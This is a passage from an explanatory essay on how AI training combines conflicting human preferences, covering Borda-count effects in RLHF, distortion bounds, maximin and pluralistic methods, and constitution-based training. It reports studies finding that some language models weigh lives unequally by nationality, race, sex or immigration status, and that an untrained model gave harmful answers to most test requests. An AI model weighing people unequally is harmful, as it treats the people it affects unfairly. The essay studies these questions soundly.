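This makes the result depend on answers that nobody would choose. If we add a third answer, C, that is a slightly worse version of B, the six raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time, but it always beats C, so it averages 70 per cent and now has the highest reward. Nobody's interests have changed, and a majority still prefers A to either alternative.

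The six could get A back by lying. If they said they preferred C to B, B would win only 40 per cent of its comparisons against each rival, and A's average of 60 per cent would be the highest. Political scientists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of tactic. Asking raters how strongly they feel would instead give everyone a reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that caters to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

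They proposed a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, so that developers can see where raters disagree. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons favoured helpful answers and half favoured harmless ones, with no labels to show which were which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A version that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13 per cent, and its accuracy in recognising helpful answers fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This approach is close to maximin, but applied to two purposes, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than to people.

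### How much average utility does pooling lose?

Real raters don't always pick the answer that is better for them. They pick it nearly every time when they have a lot at stake, but choose almost at random when they barely care, so the consistency of their votes is some evidence of how much they care.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine the limits of this evidence. They assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with that user's own utilities ranging from 0 to 1. A number β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best achievable average.

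If β is 5 and the ten raters' benefits are rescaled so that the largest is 1, the six raters who gain 0.2 from A pick it 73 per cent of the time, and the four who gain 1 from B pick it 99 per cent of the time. A then wins 44 per cent of all comparisons, so B gets the higher reward, as a utilitarian would want. But if seven raters favour A and three favour B, A wins 51 per cent, although its average benefit is 0.14 and B's is 0.30. Each person in the minority has five times as much at stake, but their choices are only about twice as far from fifty-fifty. Pooling still gives strong interests less than their full weight, and here it loses more than half of the available utility.

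Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. When β is 5, the exact limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get about 40 per cent of the best average. The Borda count's distortion is at least about β. *Nash learning from human feedback* matches the limit of β/2. In this method, two imaginary players each choose a lottery over answers, and each tries to produce the answer that raters will prefer. Developers train the model to use a lottery that no other lottery beats on average.

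In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under this restriction, but Gölz and colleagues show that the worst-case loss from RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the original model tends to give. When the two match, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to β, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. The two papers, which share an author, Nika Haghtalab, suggest that a developer who wants high average utility should worry less about disagreement among users than about where the compared answers came from.

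Both papers use a utilitarian standard, and a high average can hide a badly served group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a limited budget for collecting feedback between groups. It gives cases in which every division that maximises average utility leaves one group with utility arbitrarily close to 0, even though another division would give that group its full utility of 1 and still give the other group what it required. Weights that favour the neglected group can prevent this, but somebody has to choose them.

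### Choosing the rule openly

Developers can instead learn a separate reward for each group and decide afterwards how to combine them. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, explain what they would gain with an example of two equally large groups and three answers:

| Answer | First group | Second group | Average | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
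| First group's favourite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second group's favourite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For any two answers, half the population prefers one and half prefers the other. The pooled comparisons are therefore tied, and chance may select an answer that leaves one group with nothing. If each group has a separate reward, a developer can select the compromise by maximising either the product of the two rewards or the lower of the two. The answers also tie on average reward, so keeping the groups separate helps here only if the developer cares about how rewards are distributed between them.

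Even then, a rule applied to expected rewards does not distinguish the compromise from a coin toss between the two favourites, which gives each group 0.5 on average. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) measures welfare after any random choice has been made, which favours the compromise.

The average, the product and the minimum belong to one family. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, write it as

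W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α measures aversion to inequality. At 0 the formula gives the average. At 1, a special case replaces it with the *n*th root of the product, and as α grows without limit W approaches the lowest utility. P (10, 9 and 2) has the higher average, but at α = 1 it scores 5.65 and Q (7, 6 and 5) scores 5.94. The choice switches from P to Q just below α = 0.8. In effect the formula is the priority view with an adjustable amount of priority.

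Bakker and colleagues tested these rules with small groups in the United Kingdom, whose members wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each one. The system then combined the predictions to pick a statement. More than 65 per cent of the time, participants preferred statements chosen by average predicted agreement over the best human-written opinions.

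A further experiment compared the average, the product and the minimum, and found no reliable difference in the direction that the theory predicts. In the only statistically significant comparison, statements chosen for the highest average pleased the least satisfied member *more* than statements chosen specifically to please that member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that even the averaging system mostly raised agreement among dissenters. The predictions may also have been too rough to identify the least satisfied member correctly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in simple strategic games, likewise found that the three rules largely agreed, though in the game of Chicken, cooperation and one player giving way often produced the same total. The choice of rule matters only when the options force a trade-off, and statements drafted to win everyone's agreement may not force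 one.

### What maximin achieves and costs

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, looked at a sharper conflict. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Sort raters into groups whose choices resemble each other, and fit a reward model to each group.
2. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
3. Train the language model a little on that group's reward, and return to step 2.

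In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. A single reward model fitted to equal numbers from each group predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

The trained language models showed a similar pattern. The figures give how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's:

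| Training | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Maximin | 57.5% | 60.0% |

In this test, maximin helped the minority without hurting the majority. But the test used only 50 prompts and no human judges, and the result may have been possible because some answers suited both groups.

When no such answer exists, maximin can reduce the total benefit, as the example of the ten raters shows. If the six and the four are treated as groups, and the benefits in the table are all that either group gets, maximin on expected benefits gives answer A with a probability of 5/6. Each person can then expect 5/6 of a unit. The total expected benefit is 8.3 units, compared with 20 if everyone always got B. The people with the least at stake get their way most often, because it takes more A answers to bring them up to the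 same level. The probability would be the same with six thousand people in one group and four in the other, since the rule compares groups regardless of their size.

Aiming to raise the minimum doesn't always raise it, either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares ways of combining rewards that different groups calculate separately. On one measure, using the lowest reward made the groups slightly more equal than an adaptive rule did, with a fairness score of 0.99 against 0.97. But it left the worst-served group with a lower alignment score, 0.28 against 0.31. The differences are small, but this is the kind of result that worries critics of levelling down.

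*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes that one person with a welfare of 0 brings both the product and the minimum to 0, whatever happens to everyone else. That makes both rules hard to use where privacy requires that no individual's data change the result much. *GTAlign* (2025) adopts a product rule partly because the same property stops the system from neglecting either side completely. The two sides are the user and the language model, so it is not a rule for dividing benefits between people.

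These alternatives also have practical difficulties. Zhong and colleagues assume that developers know which group each comparison came from and that nobody votes tactically. *Projection Optimization* (2025) explains that a common shortcut for combining several rewards works for weighted sums but fails for other rules, and offers a method that needs little computation if a model has already been trained for each objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the links between these alternatives and voting theory are not yet established practice.

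Developers could avoid combining people's rewards by giving each group its own model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment that did this, with the same amount of training for each demographic group. Every model matched its group's opinions better after training, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on every dimension, including income and marital status. Equal training produced unequal results, as Sen expected of equal incomes. A telic egalitarian would regret the wider gaps even though every group gained.

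### People who never rated anything

All these methods combine the preferences of the people whose choices the developers collected. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment* from *social alignment*. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

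In one of their examples, Ted builds software to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The software infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway, so direct alignment fails. In another, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It does what he wanted, but political polarisation rises steeply and he doesn't change course, so social alignment fails.

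If an answer gave each of the ten raters 2 units and took 1 unit from each of a hundred strangers, all ten would vote for it, and no way of combining their votes would reflect the strangers' total loss of 100 units. Korinek and Balwit think that counting everybody's welfare is an ideal that can't be achieved in practice. They expect developers to have at most a partial ranking of outcomes for society, and they look to laws, social norms, markets and technical design to deal with harm to outsiders.

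Developers' rules for their models give outsiders some weight without treating them like users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should follow from the people whose interests it should weigh. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent them. The constitution mentions the golden rule and veils of ignorance as aids to judgement, and provides no formula for adding up interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed a model to consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when interpreting its rules, but told it not to pursue that aim directly unless instructed to. Neither company asked for an impartial maximiser. Even a consequentialist might approve, because maximising an approximation of the good is dangerous.

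### Do models weigh lives equally?

A trained model may give people different weights from those its developers intended. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to measure these weights in *Utility Engineering*. They asked language models many times which of two states of the world they preferred, and fitted a utility to each state, much as developers fit a reward to raters' choices. They varied the number and nationality of the people saved to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reportedly would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

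If the figure is right, GPT-4o fails a test that both pure and impure consequentialists accept. Such a rate is mistaken about value according to Sidgwick's principle of equal importance, and Eggleston's Respecter would reject it as a failure of respect. Maximin and the priority view don't support it either, since nationality isn't a measure of how well off someone is.

The rate depends heavily on how much a model's utility rises with the number of people saved. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of that number. If saving ten times as many people adds only 1 unit of utility, a gap of 1 unit between two countries becomes a rate of ten to one. A model whose utility barely rises with the number saved can therefore appear extremely biased because of a small difference between countries. The method also made the model pick one option. Someone who thinks that two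 lives matter equally would want to decline, but when a choice is required, any slight leaning looks like a moral ranking.

Later in 2025, a blogger who writes as Arctotherium applied the method to newer models and reported large differences by race, sex and immigration status in most of them. Grok 4 Fast came closest to equal weights. The results suggest that the original finding wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o, but they have the same weaknesses because they rely on the same method. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that language models' answers to surveys about values shift with small changes in presentation. The measured differences give developers a good reason to check for unequal treatment, but they are much weaker evidence that a model holds a stable view about what each life is worth, or that it would act on one.

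### Training a model on a consequentialist constitution

Developers might try to make a model give people equal weight by stating the principle and training on it. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained small models on four short constitutions: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical and "subordinate", which required the model to serve human authority. They were studying how ethical training generalises, and equal weight was only one of many ideas in the constitutions.

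Article V of the consequentialist constitution says that consequentialists generally treat "all persons' welfare with equal consideration". The other articles leave open most of the dispute about the right and the good. Article II says that right acts promote or maximise the good. Article IV accepts totals, averages, extra weight for the worse off and measures of equality, and Article IX allows satisficing and degrees of rightness, so the three officials who choose P, Q and R could all claim to be following the constitution.

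The experiment began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to be helpful. For each constitution, a larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's answers to harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The researchers then trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For some copies, the harmful requests covered many kinds of harm, while for others they covered only harassment or only illegal activity.

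The models' safe behaviour extended well beyond the requests they were trained on. The original model gave harmful answers to 92 per cent of the requests in a standard test. After training on varied requests, the consequentialist model gave harmful answers to 8 per cent, and the others to between 4 and 16 per cent. The worst of the narrowly trained models gave them to 36 per cent. Models trained only on illegal requests also became much less willing to write misinformation, although the researchers had removed misinformation from their training data.

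Ethical opinions carried over as well. The researchers asked each model whether it would endorse statements typical of different moral theories:

| Model | Agrees with utilitarian statements | Agrees with deontological statements |
|---|---|---|
| Before ethical training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, varied requests | 82% | 13% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84% | 32% |
| Consequentialist, illegal activity only | 75% | 56% |
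| Deontological, varied requests | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |

All the models learned to refuse much the same requests, but for different reasons, and those reasons influenced their answers to unrelated moral questions. Other traits transferred less clearly. The subordinate model trained on varied requests agreed with only 33 per cent of statements about deferring to authority, down from 57 per cent before training, mainly because it hedged. Training hardly changed the virtue-ethical model's agreement with statements of virtue ethics, since the original model already agreed with 93 per cent of them.

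The experiment didn't test whether the consequentialist model gives people equal weight. The model endorsed the statement that it should try to make as many people as possible happy, but someone could say that and still count some people's happiness for more. The model also never had to choose between P and Q, or between six small benefits and four large ones. Del Pinal and colleagues show that a model can learn the outlook of a moral theory from a few hundred examples. Since the constitution permits several ways of combining people's welfare, the outlook alone wouldn't determine which one the model should use.

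### Fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that telling an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several people's interests conflict. They argued that such instructions also fail to justify the system's conduct to everyone it affects, many of whom disagree about what is valuable. They proposed instead aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Mackie had taken a similar view of morality in general.

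On this view, equal respect governs how people choose the rule, but doesn't by itself determine whether the rule is a sum, a minimum or something else. This helps explain what is wrong with the hidden ballot. The four raters who lose 5 units each could complain about the result, and all ten could complain that nobody asked them whether votes or benefits should decide.

A welfare maximiser can answer that fair-minded people would choose to maximise welfare. Harsanyi's observer, imagining an equal chance of being each of the ten raters, would expect 2 units from answer B and 0.6 from answer A. A fair process also doesn't guarantee a good rule. The raters might deliberate fairly and still adopt majority voting, which leaves the four raters in the minority with nothing. If Gabriel and Keeling would object to that result, they are relying on a standard for outcomes as well as for procedures. If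 they wouldn't, it is unclear how the fair process has helped the four.

The reply is strong in this example because nearly everyone who looks at the stakes will favour B. Even Scanlon's method of comparing objections one person at a time supports B, since each of the four has more to lose than any of the six. The reply is less convincing when many more people gain from A. If six hundred raters each gain 1 unit from A, the total is higher for A, by 600 to 20, but each of the four still has a stronger objection than any of the six hundred. Reasonable people disagree about such cases, and Harsanyi's observer settles them only for those who accept that a conflict between people is like a gamble faced by one person.

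A maximiser may be right about which answer is best and still lack the authority to impose it on hundreds of millions of users who hold other views. The company would also have to estimate the stakes, which comparisons alone can't reveal. These are good reasons for a welfare maximiser to want a fair process too, since it would provide information and help catch errors. But the people who run the process must first decide who takes part and whether those with more at stake get more of a say. The ten raters can't settle these questions by voting, because they would first have to agree on how to count the votes.
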